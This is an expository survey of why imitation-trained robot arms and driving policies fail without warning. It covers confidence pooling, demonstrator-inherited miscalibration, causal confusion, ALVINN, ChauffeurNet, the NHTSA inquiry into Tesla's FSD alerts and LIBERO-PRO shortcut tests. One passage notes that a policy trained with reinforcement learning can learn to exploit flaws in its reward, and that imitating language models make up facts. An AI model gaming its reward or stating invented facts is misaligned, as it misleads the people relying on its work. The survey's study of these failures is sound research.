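Francis-Meretzki and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 random draws and got similar results for OpenVLA. They also scored 532 recorded rollouts of OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm and 780 of π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. Five simple scores based on probability or entropy all fell between 0.44 and 0.53. In these recordings, all rollouts of a given task are the same length, so duration could not have affected the results.

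### How averaging hides a short spike

Part of the problem is how a score combines hundreds of steps into one number. Suppose two rollouts each last 300 steps. In the successful one, entropy stays at 0.6 bits except for a single step at 2 bits, as the gripper lines up with the cup. In the failed one, entropy is 0.4 bits for 250 steps but rises to 1.4 bits for the 50 steps in which the arm fumbles the grasp.

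| Score | Successful rollout | Failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all steps | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Highest single step | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Highest average over any 50 steps in a row | 0.63 | 1.4 |

The overall average dilutes the fumble with 250 calm steps, so the failed rollout looks safer. The highest single step also misranks the rollouts, because one harmless spike outweighs the fumble. Only the 50-step window ranks the failed rollout as riskier.

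Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first problem the "Averaging Trap" in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on each of four LIBERO task suites, using half the rollouts to tune their scores and the other half to test them. Windows of 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best on LIBERO-10. Scoring a rollout by its highest single step did worse than using the plain average.

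The full method also gives different weight to steps where a commanded movement reverses direction, since shaking often precedes a failure. It learns from labelled successes and failures how much weight to give each of the seven parts of an action. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four suites, which makes sense for tasks that depend on grasping.

| Task suite | Plain average | Highest window | Full method |
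|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

On LIBERO-10, changing only the pooling raised AUROC from 0.468 to 0.699, so OpenVLA's probabilities did contain a signal that averaging had hidden. The full method's AUROC of 0.838 depends more on tuning to LIBERO-10, since it reached 0.715 there when Tang and colleagues tuned it on LIBERO-Spatial alone.

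These scores cover whole rollouts, so they are less useful as warnings than they look. The window with the highest value may come after the cup has fallen. Failed rollouts in LIBERO also last longer, which gives them more chances of a high value. Duration probably isn't the whole explanation, because the highest single-step value would also benefit from longer rollouts, and it did badly.

### Confidence copied from the demonstrator

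Pooling can't recover a warning that the policy never produced. Suppose the person recording the demonstrations hides a cup in one of two drawers, the left half the time and the right half the time, and always opens the correct drawer without hesitating. The closed drawers look identical on camera, so a policy trained on these recordings gives each a probability of 0.5. It picks one, opens it as briskly as the person did, and is wrong half the time.

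Leo Gao, an AI researcher, describes this problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). When a demonstrator knows something that the model doesn't, a model that imitates them guesses the missing fact and then acts as if it had observed it. A demonstrator who knows which drawer holds the cup has no reason to check both or ask where it is, so the policy doesn't either. Gao's main worry is that if developers forget to give the model a fact that the demonstrator had, the model doesn't alert them to the omission.

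The person opened the left drawer half the time, so the policy's probability of 0.5 is an accurate forecast of what the person would do. But it doesn't indicate whether the robot knows enough to act.

Entropy is 1 bit here, as it was at the box, where both options were safe. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't lower it, so by the usual definition this uncertainty is aleatoric too. An alarm that responds only to epistemic uncertainty would therefore let the robot open the wrong drawer. A new observation, such as a look inside, would help.

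The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Gao imagines a task in which using a calculator carries a small penalty. A model that copies a person will use the calculator about as often as the person did, even if it is much better or much worse at mental arithmetic.

Gao's evidence comes from language models rather than robots. He argues that GPT-2 and GPT-3 show the same problem when they make up facts, because they are also trained to imitate people who had information the models lack. Reinforcement learning would tend to correct this problem, since a policy that acts with too much or too little confidence earns less reward. But it needs a reward that captures what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit flaws in that reward.

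### When a policy treats its own guess as evidence

The policy's uncertainty about the drawers may also vanish as soon as it chooses one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in sequence models, which predict the next item from everything before it, including their own earlier actions. The paper's example has a prize in one box and a frog in another, but the same reasoning applies to the two drawers.

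Someone who watches the demonstrator open the left drawer can work out where the cup is:

P(cup on left | person opens left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 in the numerator is the probability that the person opens the left drawer if the cup is there. The 0 is the probability that they open it if the cup is on the right. The conclusion is correct because the person knew where the cup was.

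At run time, the policy picks the left drawer at random. That action goes into its history, where it looks just like the person's actions in the training data. The network therefore treats it as evidence that the cup is on the left, and the probability it gives to that jumps from ½ to 1, although the true probability is still ½. Entropy falls from 1 bit just before the choice to 0 just after it, even though the robot has learned nothing about the drawers. An alarm based on entropy could therefore go off only just before the choice.

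Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct calculation treats the policy's own action as an intervention, meaning something done to the world from outside, and not as evidence about the world. Causal inference writes this with a "do":

P(cup on left | do(open left)) = ½

If the drawer is empty and the camera shows it, the mistake soon ends. It lasts longer when the feedback is unreliable. Another of their examples is a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

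Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model treats its own pull as if it were the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the pull is stronger evidence than the loss. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with this error. In one, the model pulled a wrong lever 19 times and won 5 times. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong lever, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

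How much this matters for a robot depends on what its sensors reveal. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations make the hidden fact clear, as camera images often do. Many policies also receive no record of their past actions, which removes the most direct cause of the error. But the arm's position is a record of what the policy has just done. In the recordings, the gripper was on the left handle only when the cup was in the left drawer, so even a policy that receives only the current observation can make this mistake.

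More recordings of the same kind don't fix this problem, because the hidden fact is missing from all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action they would have taken. DAgger collects data in a similar way, though for a different reason.

### Where confidence is informative

Confidence is sometimes a useful warning. On LIBERO-Spatial, the plain average reached 0.845 for Tang and colleagues. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.832 for a token-probability score on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, but that figure is uncertain because only 26 of the 600 rollouts failed. The same score had an AUROC of 0.494 on π0, so a developer can't assume that a score that works for one policy will work for another.

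Confidence is also more informative at some points in a rollout than at others. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tracked OpenVLA's average top probability through simulated rollouts. The gap between successful and failed rollouts tended to be widest about halfway through and to close again near the end. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the gap closes because, after a failure that can't be undone, the chance of success is close to zero but the next movement may still be easy to predict.

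In one of their rollouts, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. A threshold adjusted to the stage of the task could have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle. But in another rollout, confidence dropped below the threshold during a grasp and the robot still completed the task.

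Zollo and Zemel also tried to make confidence match real success rates, so that rollouts with 80% confidence would succeed 80% of the time. Averaging confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the mismatch by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The robot still acted on the original instruction, and the rewordings affected only the confidence estimate.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues provide the strongest counter-evidence. They trained a small network to predict from the sequence of OpenVLA's action probabilities whether a rollout would succeed. On LIBERO-10, its AUROC was 0.74 on seen tasks and 0.73 on unseen ones, compared with about 0.55 for the best simple score. On the real WidowX arm, it reached 0.79 on seen tasks and 0.73 on unseen ones. The probabilities therefore contain much more information than a simple average or maximum captures. The result was weaker for π0-FAST on the Franka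 arm, at 0.64 and 0.57. Training the network also required rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) used outcome labels to change the policy itself. Godwin paired moments from a successful and a failed rollout of the same task, each taken about equally far through, and trained OpenVLA so that its average top probability was at least 0.2 higher in the successful one. On 100 test set-ups from LIBERO-10, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73 when Godwin scored both versions by their least confident action component.

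The retraining also changed how the robot moved, because the same probabilities choose its actions. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, which could be chance. Godwin also tried leaving the policy unchanged and training a simple linear readout of its internal values. The readout scored 0.64 at ranking failures, against 0.74 for the retrained policy's best confidence score, but the test was too small to show that the retrained policy was better.

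## Driving policies that failed without warning

Driving has one of the longest records of cloned policies failing, starting with ALVINN in 1988. In most of these cases, developers discovered the problem only when they let the policy drive. Its error on recorded driving had looked acceptable, and it kept producing ordinary steering and braking commands as it failed.

### ALVINN's shifted images

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads and steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre a second. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a later version that learned from a person's driving. It received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and training adjusted its weights until its steering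 matched the person's.

Pomerleau considered asking drivers to swerve on purpose, because careful driving gave the network few examples of steering back to the middle of the road. But the computer would have to stop recording while the van left its lane, or the network would learn to swerve. Drivers would also have to repeat the manoeuvre in many conditions, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

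He created the missing situations in software instead. A program made 14 copies of each camera image, shifted and rotated so that the van seemed to be off to one side or pointing the wrong way. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the person's path a short distance ahead. If a copy showed the van too far to the right on a straight road, its label was a gentle turn to the left. Each recorded frame gave 15 training pairs, 14 of which showed positions the driver had never been in.

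Long straight roads caused a related problem. The network was trained during the drive, so several minutes of straight road could make it forget how to take a bend. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a stock of 200 varied training images and controlled which ones the new images replaced.

These measures worked well enough for ALVINN to drive on real roads, but they covered only the mistakes Pomerleau had anticipated. For example, the program assumed flat ground, so it could simulate a van that had drifted in its lane but not one that had reached a steep verge. ALVINN produced a steering direction for every image, even one with no road in it. Pomerleau later added a separate estimate of how far to trust that output.

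### The brake light on the dashboard

ALVINN lacked examples, but a policy with plenty of them can still learn the wrong lesson, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) show in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Suppose a camera inside a car records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. From recordings of the driver braking for pedestrians, a network can learn either to brake for pedestrians or to brake when the light is on.

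The brake light is the easier cue. If a stop lasts three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the driver is braking in 30 frames, and the light is already on in about 29 of them. A network that relies on the light alone gets only the first frame wrong. That error matters when the network drives by itself, because nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car never starts to slow down.

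A network trained to imitate a human driver can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, instead of when a pedestrian is ahead. If an engineer covers the dashboard, the network has to use the pedestrian, and it drives better with less information. Most engineers would expect an extra input to help or at worst do nothing. Testing on held-out recordings wouldn't correct that expectation, because a person is braking in those too, so the light predicts braking just as well.

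De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen. Policies trained on these images imitated the recordings well but played worse than policies trained on the original images. To find the true causes of the player's actions, they trained one network that could work with different subsets of the inputs. They then chose among the subsets by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy play and observing its score. Both methods need information from outside the recordings.

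A confidence alarm would be little help in the car. In nearly every recorded frame with the light off, the driver isn't braking, so the policy would give "don't brake" a high probability as the car approached the pedestrian.

### The car that would not start again

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of mistake as in the dashboard light thought experiment, this time in realistic simulated driving. Their policy received a camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next right", and the car's current speed. It needed the speed to learn when to accelerate or brake, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving.

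The speed input also gave the network a shortcut, because a car waiting at a red light will almost certainly still be stationary in the next frame. Suppose a wait produces 300 frames at zero speed, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last 3. A network that always outputs "stay still" at zero speed is right in 99% of those frames, but on the road it may stay stopped after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and observed both excessive stopping and difficulty restarting.

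The stuck policy gives no sign of trouble because, in the recordings, a car at zero speed is most likely to stay still. The same bias toward staying still may be part of the reason the arm in Cowling's experiments never left its rest position.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed as well. This encouraged it to use visual cues such as open road, bends and the colour of traffic lights, so the policy depended less on the speed reading. They did not use the speed prediction to warn of failures.

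To measure driving, they created a benchmark called NoCrash in the CARLA simulator. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination within a time limit and without a collision above a set force. Running a red light doesn't end the trip unless a collision follows. The improved policy, trained on 10 hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of the simulated town, completed these shares of its trips:

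| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Moderate | 83% | 56% |
| Heavy | 42% | 24% |

These results were among the best at the time. The policy could keep to its lane in a town it had never seen, but it often failed when it had to react to other cars and pedestrians.

Adding demonstrations did not reliably fix the problem. With a 100-hour dataset, the researchers found that more data helped less after a certain amount, and could even reduce performance in unfamiliar environments. They attribute this to ordinary driving being mostly a few simple behaviours. Each extra hour adds many more frames of cruising and waiting than of rare events, so the common behaviours increasingly dominate the loss.

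Training was also unstable. Networks trained on the same recordings drove noticeably better or worse depending on their random starting weights and the order in which they received the frames. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not remove the variation. A detector fitted to the failures of one network may therefore not suit another network trained on identical data.

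### ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes

The policy in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, had far more training data and an easier problem. A separate perception system had already detected the other vehicles, so the network received an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the planned route, with surrounding cars shown as boxes. The network output a short path, and a conventional controller handled the steering and pedals. The training set held about 30 million examples, equivalent to roughly 60 days of non-stop driving.

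Plain cloning was still not enough. In simulated tests, the cloned policy had trouble with situations as common as a parked car partly blocking the lane, which it could hit or get stuck behind. The researchers made several changes:

- They hid the car's recent positions from the network in half of the training examples. Otherwise it could continue the previous motion without learning why the driver had slowed down, much as Codevilla's policy relied on speed.
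- They altered recorded paths by pushing the car up to half a metre sideways and turning it, then fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of the altered paths touched another car or left the road, which expert drivers almost never do.
- They added penalties for predicted paths that overlapped with other vehicles or left the road.
- They switched off the imitation loss for a random share of the examples, so that the penalties had more influence.

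The altered paths build on Pomerleau's shifted images. The penalties go further by adding a partial definition of bad driving, which the cloning loss lacks. With the full set of changes, the policy handled the simulated tests much better, and Waymo also used it to drive a real car.

ChauffeurNet still had no way to signal that it was about to fail. Its collision penalty compares the predicted path with where other cars went in the recording, but on the road their future positions aren't known. A car could check its planned path against predicted movements of other vehicles, but that check would be a separate component with its own errors.

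### Where imitation-trained driving stands

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tested the limits of imitation when data are plentiful. They trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Cloning alone performed well in easy scenarios, which the training data covered well. In the hardest scenarios, adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road cut failures by more than 38% compared with cloning alone.

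An average over all miles would have hidden most of this difference, because hard scenarios are rare. Unlike cloning, the combined method also trains a value function, which estimates future reward. Lu and colleagues used it to improve the driving but did not test whether it could warn of failures.

Imitation has improved a great deal since these studies. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) used imitation to train a policy that scored 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes with situations such as cut-ins and blocked lanes. The score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. The same policy more than doubled the best earlier results on two benchmarks with longer routes, but still scored well below 95 on both.

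Much of the gain came from changing the demonstrator. CARLA demonstrations usually come from a program that knows the position of every vehicle, including those a camera can't see. When it brakes for a car hidden behind a truck, the recorded images don't show why. This is the same problem as the cup hidden in one of two drawers. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the information the program could use, so that its actions better matched what the policy could sense. They also gave the policy clearer information about the intended route.

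A policy that scores 95 on Bench2Drive fails less often, which weakens any claim that cloning is unfit for driving. But it still outputs only a plan for where to drive. Bench2Drive does not measure whether a policy warns before a crash, so the score is not evidence either way about whether this one does.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

On public roads, a car that can't handle a situation may depend on a person to take over, and that person needs to know in time. This is the issue in a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision.

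Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, notes that nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors, which help in the dark and in poor visibility. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that she had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since settled on undisclosed terms.

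The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

By March 2026, NHTSA had shifted its focus from how the car reacted to how it warned the driver. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the problem as the failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". On March 18, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency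 also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 29 metres a second, so an alert one second before a collision leaves the driver almost no room to brake. Tesla's records included more crashes with missing or late alerts, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

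Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had also changed the cameras on older vehicles.

A detection rate can't be calculated from these nine crashes, because the count leaves out any case where the system warned a driver in fog and the driver took over safely. The actual number of missed warnings could also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

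NHTSA has since requested the missing figures from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026). It asked how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses Tesla recorded for two versions of a component called Vision Failsafe, what the alarm threshold is, and how many training examples show fog, glare or dust. For each crash, Tesla must also supply the number of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact.

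Several other questions concern the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can make a car brake for no reason, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

An alarm also helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that FSD was beyond its limits or that they had to intervene. It has also asked Tesla to justify public statements about FSD, including a post claiming that it "can drive in whiteout conditions".

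Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including the crash details, the alert thresholds and the changes meant to reduce false detections. The counts for Vision Failsafe were still due on August 12.

### How much of Tesla's software was imitation

The investigation concerns a warning system and does not establish that behavioural cloning caused any of the crashes. An end-to-end cloned policy is unlikely to have caused the fatal crash, given when and where it happened.

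Until early 2024, Tesla's FSD used neural networks to interpret camera images, but hand-written code handled much of the decision-making about how to drive. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single network "trained on millions of video clips". Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla did not make the change for highway driving until the end of September 2024.

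| Period | City streets | Highways |
|---|---|---|
| Before version 12 | Hand-written driving code | Hand-written driving code |
| Early 2024 to September 2024 | End-to-end network | Hand-written driving code |
| From the end of September 2024 | End-to-end network | End-to-end network |

The dates are approximate for any given car, because Tesla releases updates gradually and not all vehicles can run the newest software. The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 in November 2023, which puts it in the top row. The other three crashes in the original investigation happened before mid-October 2024, so those cars could have been running either kind of software, depending on the date and the road. For the remaining five, NHTSA's summaries give neither a date nor a software version.

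Training on video clips of driving suggests imitation, but the quoted release notes don't specify what the network learned to predict or whether Tesla added rewards, penalties or hand-written safety rules. So even a crash involving the end-to-end network would not be a clear example of plain behavioural cloning failing.

In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA first asked Tesla which software version was involved in each crash, and it asked again in July 2026. The public may not see the answer, because the *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, NHTSA's definitions for the driver-assistance crashes that carmakers must report, include a field for marking the software version as confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to withhold data on eight reported incidents, arguing that releasing it would help competitors.

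*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes newer crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged, but redactions in the federal records again limit what outsiders can learn about them. Nothing published so far links those three crashes to poor visibility.

Software version numbers would show whether an end-to-end network was driving, but not that imitation learning caused the failure. If glare hides a car from the cameras, neither hand-written code nor a network trained by imitation or with rewards can respond to it. In each case, the driver needs a warning from a component that can distinguish an empty road from a blinded camera.

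## Robot arms that carry on after a mistake

Robot arms are easier to study than cars because researchers can reset the table and run the same task hundreds of times. In many of these runs, the arm makes a mistake partway through and then performs the rest of the task as if nothing had gone wrong.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a simulated task in which a two-armed robot has to insert a key. When the robot failed to pass the key between its hands or line it up, many policies went on to the insertion movement anyway. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows a similar mistake by π0.5, a successor to π0. The arm picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate used to be.

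Some robot arms shake or hesitate as they fail, which a detector can pick up. But Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewind-IL* that after a slip or a missed contact, policies often produce actions that are consistent with one another but make no progress on the task.

### What happens when the objects move

LIBERO is the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs, and leading policies succeed in well over 90% of its rollouts. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy could therefore score well by memorising one movement for each task.

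Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested this by changing one aspect of the tasks at a time:

- the colour, texture or size of the objects
- the wording of the instruction, with the same meaning
- the background
- the starting positions of the objects
- the task itself, for example asking for the bowl instead of the bottle, using only objects and actions that appear in the training data

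They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 50 times on each of 40 tasks. The per-task results on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) give these average success rates:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Object appearance | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Background | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Object positions | 0% | 0.5% | 21% |
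| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The high scores for reworded instructions don't show that the policies understand language, because a policy that ignored the wording would get the same scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore also replaced the instruction with nonsense, and the arm followed nearly the same path as before. It did so again when they moved the target, swapped it for an unrelated object or removed it, in which case the gripper closed on empty space.

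The policies do seem to make some use of instructions. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, one part of LIBERO, all take place in the same scene, so only the instruction indicates whether to open the drawer or turn on the stove. OpenVLA succeeded in 98% of rollouts on these tasks. It probably uses the instruction to select one of ten memorised movements, which would also explain why it fails when the task or the layout is new.

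The 21% for π0.5 is an average over 40 tasks with very different results. With the objects moved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on 7 tasks and never on 25. Lee and Har later ran π0.5 on the same kind of test and got success rates between 11% and 44% in the four parts of the benchmark, so the exact figures vary between studies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that scores above 95% may hide serious weaknesses.

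### How policies learn the wrong cue

Objects in LIBERO's training data are rarely moved from their usual places, so a policy can succeed by learning where the object usually is. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but doesn't determine it. The brake light on the dashboard was another example.

Larger datasets don't necessarily prevent it. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task and the Coke task come from different parts of the collection, and the policies apparently used the look of the scene to identify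 which part it matched.

Suppose an engineer combines two equally large sets of recordings. One always shows a cup task from a camera on the left, and the other always shows a spoon task from a camera on the right. A policy can then tell which task to do from the camera angle alone. Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0, where the angle reveals nothing about the task, to 1, where each determines the other. For two sets with no tasks or angles in common, the result is:

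strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the total variety within the sets by adding the entropy of the tasks and the entropy of the camera angles in each set. This assumes that tasks and angles vary independently within a set. With one task and one angle per set, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles per set, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third. The angle still identifies the set, but not which of that set's four tasks to do.

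More variety in the training data helps only if it breaks the link between a task and incidental features such as camera angle. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, a small vision-language-action model's success on new combinations of task and angle dropped to zero.

They also tested the idea on a real arm by training π0 on two objects, each shown from only one camera angle. They then asked the policy for each object from the other angle. The shortcut score measures how strongly the policy followed the angle instead of the instruction, so lower is better.

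| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With computer-generated views from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object recorded from both angles | 0 | 75% |

The third object wasn't part of the test, but recording it from both angles made the angle less useful as a cue. This suggests that memorised movements come largely from gaps in the data and aren't an inevitable result of cloning. The result doesn't show which cues policies trained on the full collection rely on, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge.

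Shortcuts make failures hard to notice from the robot's movements. An arm that picks up the Coke by mistake may move smoothly and has a secure grip on the can, so a sensor that checks whether the gripper is holding something would not detect the mistake. Detecting it would require comparing the arm's action with the instruction.

### Success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The figures that *SAFE* gives for 2025, 80 to 90% on seen tasks and 30 to 60% on unseen ones, now look optimistic for unseen tasks in everyday surroundings. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested five VLAs on real robots in September and October 2026. In one part of the study, they trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 25 times on each of five tasks per robot. These are the averages for the most successful policy on each robot:

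| Robot | Best policy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

In the other part, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, invented tasks using whatever objects were available. The policies had no training for these tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

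The two parts used different tasks and different versions of the policies, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Task difficulty also matters. In *RoboDojo*, Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on demonstrations made for their benchmark and tested them on 18 demanding real-world tasks. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of rollouts, while people operating the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

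Average success rates don't show where attempts go wrong. When the task was to put a cube in a drawer, Nguyen and colleagues found that the arm failed to grasp and lift the cube in 12 to 48% of attempts, depending on the policy. In another task, a policy called MolmoAct2 got a laptop almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7. Human evaluators did the failure recognition in these tests and could stop a robot that was about to cause damage. They ended one policy's drawer test after a single attempt and another's microwave test after nine.

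### Policies that try again

When a robot arm misses a cup, many recent policies reopen the gripper and try again instead of carrying it empty to the shelf. Retrying doesn't by itself show that the policy has detected the failure, because a policy can learn to retry in several ways that don't require it to estimate whether the task is going well.

A robot arm that reaches for a cup again after missing it may just be repeating its first attempt. If the arm draws back and the cup is still standing, the camera image looks much like it did before the first reach, so the policy produces the same movement.

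Corrective demonstrations, such as those in the toilet-cleaning data, teach retries more directly. If the recordings show a person opening the gripper whenever it has missed a cup and closed beside it, cloning teaches the policy to do the same.

Reinforcement learning can produce retries without a person demonstrating them. If the robot gets a reward only for putting a cup on the shelf, lifting an empty gripper never leads to a reward, but reopening it sometimes does, so training makes reopening more likely after a miss. Some of these methods also train a value function, which estimates the chance of success. That estimate helps train the policy, but an operator can't see it if the robot runs only the policy.

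Retries turn some failing rollouts into successes, so cloned policies don't always carry on blindly after a mistake. But retries don't show that these policies can detect when another attempt is pointless. Chen and colleagues saw real arms repeat ineffective actions.

### When another attempt is pointless

Repeated misses are evidence that something is wrong with more than the last grasp. Suppose 95 cups in 100 are ordinary, and the arm has a 70% chance of grasping one on each attempt. The other 5 are slightly too wide for the gripper, so every attempt fails. After n misses, the probability that the cup is too wide is:

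P(too wide | n misses) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ)

This is about 15% after one miss, 66% after three and 96% after five, so a second attempt is sensible but a sixth is almost certainly a waste of time.

A policy that receives only the current image can't make this calculation, because the scene may look the same before the second attempt as before the sixth. A memory would let the policy keep track of its failed attempts, but cloning would teach it to use that information only if the demonstrators had changed their behaviour after several misses. If they always succeeded on the second attempt, the recordings contain no example of what to do after five misses.

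Researchers could test whether a policy recognises failure or only reacts to a slip by giving it two cups that both slip on the first attempt. One is an ordinary cup that they pull free with a thread, and the other is too wide to grasp. A policy that only reacts would reopen the gripper after every miss. A policy that recognises failure would lower its estimate of success as the misses with the wide cup added up, and would then stop, ask for help or try a different grip.

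Stopping after three attempts wouldn't be enough by itself to show that the policy recognises failure, because it could have copied demonstrators who gave up after three. The test would also need a failure that appears in none of the corrections, such as a cup that sticks to the gripper when the arm tries to release it on the shelf. The failure signal should rise in that case too, but stay low for something new and harmless, such as a patterned tablecloth.

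Removing the object, as *LIBERO-PRO* did, is a simple version of this test because no attempt could succeed. The arm's path hardly changed. However, Zhou and colleagues compared movements with and without the object, and did not measure how a policy trained to retry responds as its attempts keep failing.

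## What a failure-recognition mechanism must provide

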